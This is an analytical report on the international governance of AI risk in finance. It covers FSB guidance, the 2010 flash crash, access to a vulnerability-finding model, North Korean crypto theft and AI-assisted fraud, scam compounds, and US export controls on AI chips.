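The political scientist Beth Simmons (2001) explains in *The International Politics of Harmonization* why some financial rules spread more easily than others. In her account, a dominant financial centre such as the United States, too large for others to pressure, first adopts a new rule for its own reasons. The outcome then depends on whether foreign regulators gain by copying the rule, and on how much harm the centre suffers if they don't.

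| | Others gain by copying | Others gain by staying looser |
|---|---|---|
| Looser rules abroad harm the centre a lot | Bank capital: markets do much of the work, and a common body helps | Money laundering: the centre has to apply pressure |
| Looser rules abroad harm the centre little | Accounting standards: markets do most of the work | Sharing information about securities trading: deals between pairs of countries |

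A bank that is known to meet the capital standard can borrow more cheaply, so a regulator that ignores the standard hurts the banks it supervises. Money laundering rules create the opposite incentive, because a country can attract deposits by not checking where the money comes from. The large economies therefore set up a separate body, the Financial Action Task Force, which publicly lists countries with weak controls.

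Rules for banks' use of AI seem to fall between these two cases. Lenders can compare two banks' capital ratios, but nobody publishes a comparable figure for how well a bank supervises its software, so markets reward good practice only weakly. But careless AI controls endanger the bank itself, while taking dirty money may not. Simmons's argument also implies that if the dominant centre prefers light regulation, the same market forces can spread it.

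### Shared suppliers and faster attacks

Financial firms already use AI widely. The Financial Stability Board's June 2026 consultation, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, reported that banks were building AI into fraud detection, credit risk and internal controls, but were more cautious about using it for core financial decisions. Large trading firms and asset managers were early users of machine learning. In some countries, smaller lenders rely on outside AI companies to help score borrowers.

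When banks depend on the same supplier, their software is more likely to fail at the same time. Suppose each of ten banks has a 1% chance of a serious software failure in a given year. If their systems are independent, the chance that all ten fail in the same year is practically zero. If they all run on one provider's system, it is 1%. The average number of failures is 0.1 a year in both cases, so a supervisor who looks at one bank at a time would see no difference. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike accidentally disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world, including some at banks.

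AI also helps people find flaws in software. Suppose a bank needs 20 days to test and install a fix, and attackers need 30 days after its release to work out how to exploit the flaw. The bank is safe with ten days to spare. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 5 days, the bank is exposed for 15. It could install the fix sooner by testing less, but the CrowdStrike failure showed that a poorly tested update can itself crash computers.

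### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Automated systems can also cause trouble by reacting to each other. The best-documented case is the American stock market's collapse and recovery on the afternoon of 6 May 2010. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission reconstructed the events in a joint report. The collapse happened long before today's AI models, and the program at its centre followed fixed instructions.

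At 2:32 p.m., with investors already nervous about Greek debt, an American fund manager started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures that track the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts at first, then began to sell, largely to each other. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. Few real buyers were left, but volume was high, and the program sold faster when volume was high. If the same contracts change hands so often that volume rises from 10,000 to 40,000 a minute, a program set to sell 9% of volume raises its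 sales from 900 to 3,600 a minute.

By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. At one point the Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, on the day. Traders' systems withdrew from the market for individual shares, and more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier. Some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. At 2:45:28 the Chicago exchange's safety mechanism stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and the market recovered most of its losses within half an hour.

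Part of the selling pressure came from abroad. American prosecutors later charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with placing huge orders he meant to cancel to push prices down. Britain extradited him, and he pleaded guilty in 2016. Economists still disagree about how much he contributed to the crash.

Modern AI could make such an episode more or less likely. A system that learns might detect that prices no longer make sense and stop selling, which the 2010 program could not do. But if many firms train their systems on similar data, or use the same supplier's model, more of them may sell at the same moment. The pause worked in 2010 because one exchange handled all trading in the E-Mini, but no authority can stop trading in several countries at once.

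### What the Financial Stability Board did in 2026

The FSB's consultation, published on 10 June and open for comment until 22 July, proposed 12 practices. The first four concern how a firm is run, and include having the board of directors set the approach to AI and making someone accountable for each part of it. Six more apply to a system from selection to daily use, and cover the quality of its data, how well staff can explain its results, how they test it and when a person should oversee it. The last two deal with cyber risk and with outside suppliers, including the danger of depending on too few of them.

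Firms may choose which of these practices to adopt. The FSB wrote that they "are not intended to establish an international standard", and under its charter none of its decisions are binding. Even so, two associations of large banks, BPI and IIB, warned in their reply against requirements that would put banks "at a competitive disadvantage relative to nonbank firms". The same complaint had held up capital rules in the 1980s, though it then concerned foreign competitors rather than domestic ones.

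The practices are guidance for banks on managing their own AI and, according to Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on 'sound' AI practices for financial institutions* (2026), the related cyber risks. They cannot stop someone else from using a frontier model against a bank. In a letter to G20 finance ministers and central bankers published on 31 August, Andrew Bailey, the FSB chair and governor of the Bank of England, called the effect of frontier AI on cyber risk the "most immediate concern" for the financial system. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (Martin, 2026) reports that he asked firms to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies".

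*Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Bailey wanted banks to be able to rebuild critical systems from "bare metal", meaning on wiped machines with nothing installed. He also expected faster patching to cause its own problems if testing could not keep up. He wrote that many countries had no system for managing the release of advanced models, and he asked governments to make safe release a priority. Bank supervisors cannot manage releases themselves because they have no authority over the companies that build the models.

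The ministers met in Asheville, North Carolina, on the day the letter came out and the day after. They failed to agree on a joint declaration, so the American hosts issued the U.S. Treasury's *G20 Chair's Statement* (2026) instead. Every member present accepted it except China, which objected to four of its 17 paragraphs. Brown (2026), in *China's objections derail G20 finance statement*, reports that trade surpluses were among the disputed issues. Kirton (2026), in *Promising Progress from the G20 Finance Ministerial Meeting at Asheville*, adds critical minerals, poor countries' debts and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz.

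China did not object to the paragraph on financial regulation, in which ministers looked forward to the final version of the FSB's practices. But that paragraph did not include Bailey's request about releasing models. Kirton found few references to AI in the statement and concluded that the finance ministers had largely left the subject to the G20's innovation ministers, who began their meeting nearby on 1 September.

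The FSB delivered the final practices in October with another letter from Bailey, ahead of a G20 meeting in Bangkok on the 15th. The letter again listed AI among the main risks, alongside volatile government bond markets and private credit. *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (Basar, 2026) reports that the FSB also said safe adoption of AI would remain on its agenda in 2027. The G20 had asked for a voluntary guide and received it within the year, but governments had not yet answered the harder request in the August letter.

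### European, American and Chinese rules

The European Union's AI Act treats software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, unless its purpose is to detect fraud. The software's makers must control the quality of the data, keep records and design the system so that people can oversee it. Banks that use it must assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were not ready.

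The United States has no equivalent federal law. Lenders there follow older rules that apply whatever technology they use. One requires them to give rejected applicants specific reasons, which is difficult if nobody can explain the model's output. Supervisors have also issued guidance since 2011 on how banks should test their models. The Trump administration wants fewer rules, and Kirton reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent sought support for deregulation at Asheville.

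China regulates the same activities through several laws. Its 2021 law on personal information lets people ask for an explanation of an automated decision that greatly affects them, and refuse one made by software alone. Banks that lend online may not outsource their core risk controls. Since October 2024, firms that trade by computer program have had to report to the exchange before they start. The exchanges apply extra scrutiny to accounts that place or cancel at least 300 orders a second or 20,000 a day.

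These rules place more similar demands on lenders than the governments' rhetoric suggests, since all three governments expect a lender to be able to explain why it turned someone down. A bank that operates in all three markets can comply with each set of rules, at some expense. The differences are more serious for a supervisor who wants to know how many banks depend on one AI supplier, because each country collects different information and may not share it.

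### Who could use Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to City AM's *Andrew Bailey steers push for Anthropic to meet global watchdog over Mythos*. The company first gave access to organisations that could use the model to repair important software, and did not release it to the public.

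Anthropic's named launch partners were all based in the United States, and JPMorgan Chase was the only bank among them. About 40 more organisations received access, but Anthropic did not publish a full list, so the number of foreign banks among them is unclear. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, also tested the model.

Most other financial authorities had to learn about the model secondhand. In May, City AM reported that Anthropic would brief the FSB's members on the weaknesses Mythos had found, after Bailey pushed for a meeting. A briefing could warn supervisors, but it would not let a bank in Frankfurt or São Paulo use Mythos to search its own code. In June the American government tightened control further. At one point it restricted Mythos to US nationals, according to Reuters' *AI-driven cyber risk is top concern for global financial stability, watchdog says* (2026).

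In August, Bailey wrote that "the risks associated with frontier AI will not respect national borders", as quoted in *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability* (Roland, 2026). He asked for safe release "on a global basis" but did not criticise the United States by name. Meanwhile, banks without access had to plan for attacks by a kind of tool they could not try out.

There are good reasons to limit access. Thieves could also use a model that finds flaws for defenders, and each additional user creates another opportunity for someone to steal or misuse it. Banks without access also benefit from fixes made by others. When Microsoft fixes a flaw that Mythos found in Windows, every bank that runs Windows can install the fix. Unequal access matters most for software that a bank wrote for itself, and large banks have a great deal of it, some decades old.

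The United States has an interest in sharing the model as well as in protecting it, since American banks lend to and trade with foreign ones every day. Suppose, to use invented figures, that access would cut a foreign bank's annual chance of a crippling attack from 4% to 2%, and that such an attack would cost American firms $500 million. Sharing the model is then worth $10 million a year to the United States. If sharing also adds a 0.1% chance of a leak that would do $5 billion of damage, the expected cost is $5 million and sharing is worthwhile. At a 0.5% chance, the expected cost is $25 million and sharing is not. This comparison suggests that lowering the risk of a leak could narrow the disagreement. Anthropic could do this by running the model on a foreign bank's code under its own supervision, which would still give the bank much of the benefit.

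### Is it rivalry or slowness?

Financial supervisors have been slow in the past, taking 14 years after Herstatt's failure to agree on a capital standard. The FSB moved faster on AI, with a study of the risks in 2024 and final practices in October 2026, but Mythos appeared before it had finished. China's acceptance of the paragraph on financial regulation at Asheville suggests that rivalry with the United States did not delay the practices. This is modest evidence, because a voluntary guide for banks does not threaten either country.

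But rivalry can cause slowness, even between allies. After the 2008 crisis, the Basel Committee wrote stricter capital rules, known as Basel III. In October 2025 the FSB reported that members had still not fully implemented them and that the impetus for reform might be weakening. The European Union has twice postponed the part on trading risks because it did not want its banks to face tighter rules than American ones. Each side may be willing to apply the rule if the other does, as in the assurance game, but neither wants to go first.

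Decisions about access to Mythos, by contrast, did not require a committee to agree. A company chose its partners and a government restricted who could use the model, both within weeks. Concern about rivals probably influenced the government's decision, but rivalry with China cannot be the whole explanation, because limiting access to US nationals also excludes British and German bankers. Fear of leaks explains the restriction at least as well.

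The most sensitive discussions have moved to a smaller group, the rich democracies of the G7. Their finance chiefs talked separately about advanced AI models during the Asheville meeting, according to Adnkronos' *G20 finance leaders kick off meeting in U.S* (2026). In October Japan's finance minister said that the G7 would hold exercises to rehearse an AI-related crisis, as EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026) reports. Friendly governments can share details of their banks' weaknesses more safely among themselves than in the G20, which includes Russia. But the world's four largest banks by assets are Chinese, and a serious attack on one of them would reach G7 banks through the same kind of unfinished payments that spread the losses from Herstatt.

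## North Korean theft, AI-assisted fraud and the split over sanctions

Part of the cyber risk that Andrew Bailey described to the G20 comes from North Korea's government. Its hackers have stolen about $12.8 billion in cryptocurrency since 2017, according to *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*, an analysis by TRM Labs, a company that traces such thefts. The money helps pay for the country's nuclear weapons, but the thieves need brokers and banks abroad to spend it. The United States, China and Russia all voted for UN sanctions that oblige every state to freeze such funds, but no longer agree on how to enforce them.

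### From Bybit to Binance

On 21 February 2025, hackers stole nearly $1.5 billion from Bybit, one of the largest cryptocurrency exchanges. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a group within North Korea's foreign intelligence service. The fullest public account is *The DPRK’s Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025), by the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), which eleven governments run. The hackers broke into the network of one of Bybit's software suppliers, probably by posing as recruiters to one of the supplier's developers. They then changed what Bybit's staff saw on their screens, so that staff who thought they were approving a routine transfer gave the hackers control of the funds.

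On 29 October 2026, hackers took about $6.36 billion from Binance, the world's largest exchange, most of it in about 20 minutes. The FBI blamed the same group (ABC News, *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance*, 2026). The loss equals 22% of North Korea's 2025 gross domestic product (Lee, *North Korea has every incentive to keep stealing crypto, analysts say*, 2026). President Trump said that if North Korea was responsible, "we'll talk to them about it".

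The table combines figures from TRM Labs, the monitoring team, the tracing company Chainalysis, and the US State Department. The State Department's total for 2025 appears in Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026).

| Period | Amount stolen | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $660 million | Chainalysis |
| 2024 | $1.19 to $1.34 billion | MSMT; Chainalysis |
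| 2025 | More than $2 billion | US State Department |
| 2026, to 30 October | $7.4 billion | TRM Labs |

Binance accounts for 86% of the 2026 figure. The other thefts that year came to about $1 billion, including $351.6 million taken in September from the exchange Bitget, whose head blamed North Korea, according to Reddy (2026), in *North Korean cybercriminals linked to $352M heist from crypto exchange Bitget*. Excluding Binance, the hackers stole less in 2026 than in 2025.

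These totals are estimates, because investigators have to decide which thefts to attribute to North Korea. According to the South Korean news report *전 세계 코인 해킹 피해 89%가 북한 연관…5년간 18조원 탈취 추정* (이, 2026), Chainalysis counts $13.24 billion since 2021, more than TRM Labs finds over a longer period. But the two companies nearly agree on North Korea's share of the cryptocurrency stolen worldwide in 2026, at 85% and 89%.

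### Turning coins into money

Stolen coins are easy to follow because a public ledger called a blockchain records every transfer. The companies that issue some coins can also freeze them. The hackers therefore swap what they steal for coins that nobody can freeze, mix these with other people's money and move them between blockchains. They then sell the coins to brokers for ordinary currency.

A theft can fail when the thieves try to cash out. In March 2024 North Korean programmers working inside a small gaming project, Munchables, took coins worth $62.5 million. Limits on transfers slowed them so much that they cashed out only about $6,000, and they returned the rest the next day. After the Binance theft, issuers and the security council of one blockchain froze nearly $2.7 billion, or 42% of the loss. The thieves still held $2.4 billion in coins that have no issuer, so recovering that part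 depends largely on the exchanges and brokers that might buy them.

Most of the brokers are in China. MSMT found that North Korea had used at least 15 Chinese banks to launder money from thefts and from its workers abroad. Since 2023 MSMT members had given China the names, bank accounts and identity documents of suspected launderers, and China had not indicated any action. China may have acted without telling its rivals, but they have no way to check.

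Russia's part is less direct. North Korean hackers have rented extortion tools from Russian criminal groups, and Russian individuals run many of the cryptocurrency mixing services. The monitoring team describes these groups as criminals, not agents of the Russian state.

### What AI added

The best evidence of North Korean use of AI concerns fake job applications. North Korean IT workers pose as citizens of other countries, take remote jobs at foreign companies and hand most of their pay to the government. They typically earn $3,500 to $10,000 a month. The journal article *AI In Cyber And The UN’s Role In Competitive Global Disorder* describes how they use language models to invent work histories, pass technical interviews and do the work. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that some of the workers using its Claude models seemed unable to write basic code or communicate professionally in English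 without them. North Korea had needed years to train workers for these jobs, so AI may have increased the number it can place.

However, the scheme worked before these tools were widely available. Christina Chapman, an American, helped the workers deceive more than 300 American businesses by keeping company laptops at her home in Arizona, which made the workers appear to be in the United States. Most of this happened between 2020 and 2023, and OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of 2022.

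The monitoring team reports that hackers also use chatbots to write more convincing messages and develop malicious code. OpenAI reported in February 2025 that North Korean users had asked its models for help debugging code and researching cryptocurrency. TraderTraitor has had accounts with ChatGPT and DeepSeek, a Chinese model, but the accounts alone do not show how much the chatbots helped.

The evidence that AI was used is weaker still for the largest thefts. TRM Labs wrote in April 2026 that its analysts had "begun to speculate" about AI. EconoTimes' *AI Helps North Korean Hackers Target High-Value Crypto Firms* (2026) reports that researchers think AI may be helping the hackers choose targets. Greig's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026) reports that the hackers moved the coins stolen from Binance through thousands of seemingly automated transactions, but ordinary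 software can do that too. North Korean hackers had already stolen $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016 and about $600 million from the Ronin network, which served an online game, in early 2022.

AI seems to have made familiar methods cheaper and easier for less skilled people to use, but none of these reports shows that a major theft depended on it. However, AI companies can report only on the user accounts they catch, and a hacker who runs an openly available model on his own computer leaves them no record.

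### Russia ends the UN panel

The UN Security Council first imposed sanctions on North Korea after the country's nuclear test in 2006 and set up a committee of its members to oversee them. In 2009 it added a Panel of Experts to investigate violations. The panel needed a new mandate every year, and on 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members voted in favour, and China abstained. The panel closed at the end of April.

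Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzia, argued that the sanctions had not achieved their purpose and were hurting ordinary North Koreans, and that the panel had come to repeat biased Western information. Russia wanted the sanctions to expire unless the Council renewed them. China supported an expiry date and argued that sanctions should serve a political settlement and not continue indefinitely. An expiry date would shift power from the United States, which can now keep the sanctions in force by vetoing any attempt to lift them, to Russia and China, either of which could end them by vetoing a renewal.

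Other governments suspected that Russia cast the veto to hide its own sanctions violations. The panel had been investigating North Korean arms shipments to Russia, which broke an embargo that Russia had voted for. South Korea's ambassador compared the veto to destroying a security camera to avoid being caught.

Russia's later behaviour supports that suspicion. In 2017 it voted for a resolution that required states to send North Korean workers home by the end of 2019. MSMT's *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) estimates that 15,000 to 30,000 North Korean workers were in Russia at the end of 2025, some of them building military drones, and describes a visa scheme that disguises workers as students. Lee cites an estimate that North Korea has earned $22 billion since 2022 by supporting Russia's war in Ukraine, which is more than the total that TRM Labs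 counts for all its cryptocurrency thefts.

The repeated game in the first section assumes that the other players will punish a cheater because they gain nothing by sparing it. But Russia now gains by sparing North Korea, since punishing it would mean losing ammunition and workers during a war.

### A monitoring team without China and Russia

In October 2024 eleven states founded the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to continue the panel's work.

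| | UN Panel of Experts, 2009–2024 | Monitoring team, since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Security Council resolutions | An agreement among its members |
| Members | Eight experts, including one from China and one from Russia | Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea and the United States |
| Access to information | Replies from governments, visits and public sources | Members' intelligence, private companies and public sources |
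| Audience | The Security Council and its committee | Any government or company that will act |

The panel's letters carried an authority that the new team's lack, because the Security Council had urged all states to cooperate with the panel, though neither body could force a government to answer questions. The team tries to make up for this by notifying countries before it publishes. It contacted 35 countries before releasing its 2026 report on workers abroad and offered to include new information from their replies.

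The team can also be blunter, because no Chinese or Russian expert helps draft its reports, and it can publish its members' intelligence on Chinese banks and brokers. *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025), from 38 North, an American website on North Korea, calls the team's cyber report one of the most detailed assessments of the subject. But it faults the report for listing many laundering methods without showing how they connect, so governments with few staff have to work out for themselves where to intervene.

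North Korea, the country under investigation, predictably calls the team a "ghost group" (Hou, 2026, *North Korea denounces MSMT as ‘ghost group’ over its overseas labor findings*). A more serious weakness is that every member is an ally or close partner of the United States, which gives other governments an excuse to dismiss the team's findings as partisan. The team also has to watch from a distance, and its estimate that China hosts between 20,000 and 70,000 North Korean workers is too wide to show whether China is sending many of them home.

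The sanctions are still binding, and the UN committee still exists. On 13 November 2026 the committee amended one entry on its list, according to Mr. Sanctions' *Security Council 1718 Sanctions Committee Updates One Entry on Its Sanctions List* (2026). But it decides by consensus, so new penalties now come from individual governments. In October the eleven states and the European Union welcomed new American, Australian and European sanctions. North Korea called their statement a "strategic failure", according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026).

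### How the Financial Action Task Force applies pressure

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an anti-money-laundering body founded by the G7 in 1989, relies more on banks than on votes to impose each new penalty. It has about 40 members, and regional bodies extend its standards to more than 200 countries and territories. The standards are non-binding recommendations, including one that banks must know who their customers are.

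Countries review each other. A team of officials from several countries studies a government's laws, then visits to find out whether the police and banks apply them. Members of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) or of a regional body discuss the findings and adopt a report. A country with serious failings usually has a year to improve. If it does not, the FATF may put it on the "grey list", with an agreed plan and deadlines, and removes it only after another visit. The FATF asks all governments to require extra checks on business with countries on the "black list", or to restrict that business. North Korea and Iran have been on this list for years, and Myanmar joined them in 2022.

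Banks react to the lists because dealing with a listed country means more checks and more risk. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), by Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund, estimates that grey-listing reduces a country's foreign capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of its gross domestic product. The exact figure is uncertain because listed countries often have other problems that deter investors.

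Listing also seems to change what governments do. *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), by the political scientist Julia Morse, found that listed countries were quicker to pass laws against financing terrorism than similar unlisted countries. Such laws can go unused, but Pakistan went further. While on the grey list from 2018 to 2022, it completed 34 required steps, and its courts convicted Hafiz Saeed of financing terrorism. India and the United States blame Saeed for the 2008 attacks in Mumbai. China, a close partner of Pakistan, had reportedly dropped its objection to Pakistan's listing.

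The black list has had much less effect on North Korea, which already had few links to foreign banks. Pressure on the countries where its brokers work could have more effect. The FATF extended its standards to cryptocurrency businesses in 2019, but by 2025 fewer than a third of the countries and territories it had assessed were mostly compliant. A launderer can look for a business in one of the others, so a country that tightens its rules gains only limited protection until most others do the same.

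In February 2023, a year after the invasion of Ukraine, the FATF suspended Russia's membership, saying Russia's actions violated the organisation's principles. Russia could no longer take part in meetings, but it still had to follow the standards and stayed in the regional body for Eurasia. Ukraine has repeatedly asked the FATF to put Russia on the black list, which China and India reportedly opposed. Because the FATF decides by consensus, it can pressure a middle-sized country more easily than a great power with supporters among the members.

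### Scam compounds in South-East Asia

Criminal groups in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos run online fraud from guarded compounds. In 2023 the UN human rights office estimated that at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia might be forced to work in them. Many had answered advertisements for ordinary jobs. The workers befriend strangers online and persuade them to put their savings into fake investments. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) put losses in East and South-East Asia at $18 billion to $37 billion in 2023, and the US Treasury estimated that Americans lost at least $10 billion to such groups in 2024.

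Video calls used to be risky for scammers because they could expose a person who did not match the photographs. Software can now replace a face and imitate a voice during a call. In October 2024 Hong Kong police arrested 27 people accused of using fake faces in romance scams that took about $46 million. Earlier that year an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong sent about $25 million to thieves after a video call in which his colleagues were all fake. Neither group is known to have worked from a scam compound, but the compounds can buy the same software.

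UNODC found that mentions of deepfakes in online criminal markets rose by more than 600% in the first half of 2024. That figure shows growing interest but doesn't measure how much money was stolen using them, and the fraud was already enormous before the software was good. Automatic translation may matter as much as fake faces, since it lets a worker who speaks only Chinese deceive someone in Ohio. If chatbots eventually replace the workers, the groups will no longer need large compounds, which satellites can photograph and where workers can escape and talk to the police.

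Some businesses launder money for both the scam compounds and North Korea, so closing such a business hurts both. The US Treasury found that Huione Group, a Cambodian company, had laundered at least $4 billion between 2021 and January 2025, including $37 million from North Korean thefts and a larger amount from scams.

### Why rivals act against the scammers

In 2023 China issued arrest warrants for the families that ran scam compounds in Laukkaing, a town in Myanmar near the Chinese border. Rebel forces then attacked the area, apparently with China's consent, and authorities in Myanmar handed over more than 40,000 suspects. In February 2025, after traffickers abducted a Chinese actor, Thailand cut off electricity and fuel to compounds across the border in Myanmar. Militias there released about 7,000 people, and officials from China, Thailand and Myanmar arranged their return home.

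The United States has mostly used financial penalties. In October 2025 it joined Britain in imposing sanctions on Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate, and charged its chairman, Chen Zhi, with running scam compounds. The company denied wrongdoing. American prosecutors also took control of about 127,000 bitcoins, then worth some $15 billion. A Chinese government agency accused the United States of obtaining the coins by hacking. In January 2026 Cambodia arrested Chen and sent him to China, which had pursued him separately from the United States.

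They act against the compounds because the scammers rob citizens of both countries and offer neither government an advantage over the other. North Korea, by contrast, supplies Russia with ammunition, and China does not want a collapse on its border. Raids also do not require either country to admit inspectors or reveal military secrets, and each benefits from its own raids even if the other does nothing.

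When states act separately, however, one state's enforcement can push scammers toward another's citizens. Suppose a compound could take $100 million a year from Chinese victims or $80 million from Americans, and would lose everything in a raid. If the chance of a raid is 10% in both cases, the compound can expect $90 million from targeting Chinese victims and $72 million from targeting Americans. If China raises the chance to 40% for compounds that target its citizens, the expected income from Chinese victims drops to $60 million, and the scammers do better to target Americans. In 2025 a commission of the US Congress reported such a pattern, with losses falling in China and rising in the United States, though better reporting may explain part of the American increase.

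Joint pressure from China and the United States would also work better on the governments that host the scam compounds, some of whose officials have profited from them. Cambodia depends on Chinese investment and sells much of what it makes to the United States. If both powers want a compound closed, its protectors cannot turn to one for help against the other, as North Korea can.

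## Export controls on AI chips, smuggling and model copying

Every major power, including China, voted for the original sanctions on North Korea. American export controls on AI chips target China, so they never depended on its agreement. The United States is trying to limit what Chinese companies can build by denying them compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres.

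### Why governments can control chips

Ideas, data and copied model files cross borders easily, but advanced chips are physical objects that very few companies can make. Nvidia, in California, designs most of the chips used for AI. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the chips' finest patterns. Most of this work relies on some American software, equipment or parts, and the United States claims authority over foreign-made goods that depend on them.

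*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes three properties that make compute practical to regulate. Outsiders can detect large training runs, which need big buildings and a lot of electricity. Suppliers can refuse to serve a buyer, and officials can measure how many operations a chip performs. Hatz found that several writers compare chips to the enriched uranium that nuclear inspectors track.

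But nuclear inspectors keep tracking uranium after delivery, while export controls alone provide no way to check where a chip went or who is using it. Ansari also warns that chip manufacturing may not stay so concentrated for long.

### From October 2022 to the rule on remote use

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. It defined the banned chips by their performance, so Nvidia designed slower versions for China that fell just below the limits. The department tightened the limits a year later, and Nvidia designed another chip, the H20. The United States has since both tightened and loosened the controls.

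| Date | American step | Effect on China's access |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Extends the limits to most of the slower versions | Tighter |
| January 2025 | Issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips | Tighter, on paper |
| April 2025 | Requires a licence for the H20 | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Looser |
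| July 2025 | Lifts the restriction on the H20 | Looser |
| December 2025 | Allows sales of the more powerful H200 | Looser |
| November 2026 | Restricts the remote use of chips by Chinese companies | Tighter |

China was slow to buy the chips that the United States allowed it to import. It restricted imports of the H20 after July 2025, and Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November 2026. The United States also limits the trade. According to IFP, an American think tank, US officials must refuse an export if they judge that it would take chips away from American customers.

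The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026, the day of the Shenzhen meeting. Until then, it was generally legal for a Chinese company to rent banned chips in a data centre abroad, provided neither the chips' owner nor the owner's parent company was headquartered in China. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs the controls, said the rule was meant to stop companies from using remote access to get around limits on shipments. It added that the National Security Council had written the rule with the Treasury, whose secretary had championed the AI alert channel with China.

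According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires exporters to get a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies based in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of processing performance. An Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, scores about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 of them. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above this level have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

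The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that work as one. A Chinese company might therefore rent several hundred chips in each of many unconnected data centres. That would be enough to answer customers' questions, but awkward for training a large model, because training requires the chips to exchange data constantly.

The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where American officials see a risk of smuggling. Companies with American headquarters can qualify for an exemption. The exemption makes sense if these companies are easier to supervise, but it also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones in countries whose customs officers will have to help enforce the controls.

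### China's answer in rare earths

China has its own leverage in rare earths, 17 metals used in strong magnets and other products. It mines about 70% of the world's supply and refines about 90%. In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Within weeks, some foreign car factories ran short of magnets and stopped production. The United States responded by blocking sales of chip-design software to China, then lifted the block in July as part of a truce.

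The truce broke down that autumn. On 29 September the United States extended its export restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms that they own by half or more. On 9 October China adopted the American method of claiming authority over products made abroad. It announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up even 0.1% of the goods' value, and that it would review sales for advanced chipmaking case by case. Three weeks later Trump and Xi met in South Korea and agreed to suspend the American rule and the Chinese controls for a year.

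Both governments stepped back because each could seriously harm the other. But this restraint may weaken over time, because every threat gives the other side a reason to find new suppliers. The US Defense Department had already invested in an American rare-earth mine in July 2025, and China was spending heavily on its own chip industry. These investments make each side less vulnerable to the other's threats, which could make the next confrontation harder to settle.

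### Smuggled chips and how researchers count them

Chinese companies get around the chip controls by buying smuggled chips, renting chips abroad and training their own models on answers from American models. Smuggling usually starts with a little-known company outside China that orders far more chips than its business seems to need. Brokers then send the chips on to China. In the largest case, American prosecutors accuse people connected with the server maker Supermicro of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion. The indictment says that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025.

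*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives the most detailed estimate. It estimates that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of all the AI computing power in China, and the share ranges from about a fifth at the low end to more than half at the high end.

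Epoch combined two separate estimates. The first was based on chips leaving legal supply chains. Epoch added up the chips reported in court cases and press investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100 equivalents, then lowered the total for allegations that may be false and raised it for undiscovered smuggling. This gave a middle figure of 530,000.

The second estimate, 700,000, started from sales inside China, where selling the chips is legal and dealers advertise for customers. Epoch assumed that 38 to 150 dealers operated in 2024, most selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It also allowed for chips that never pass through a dealer.

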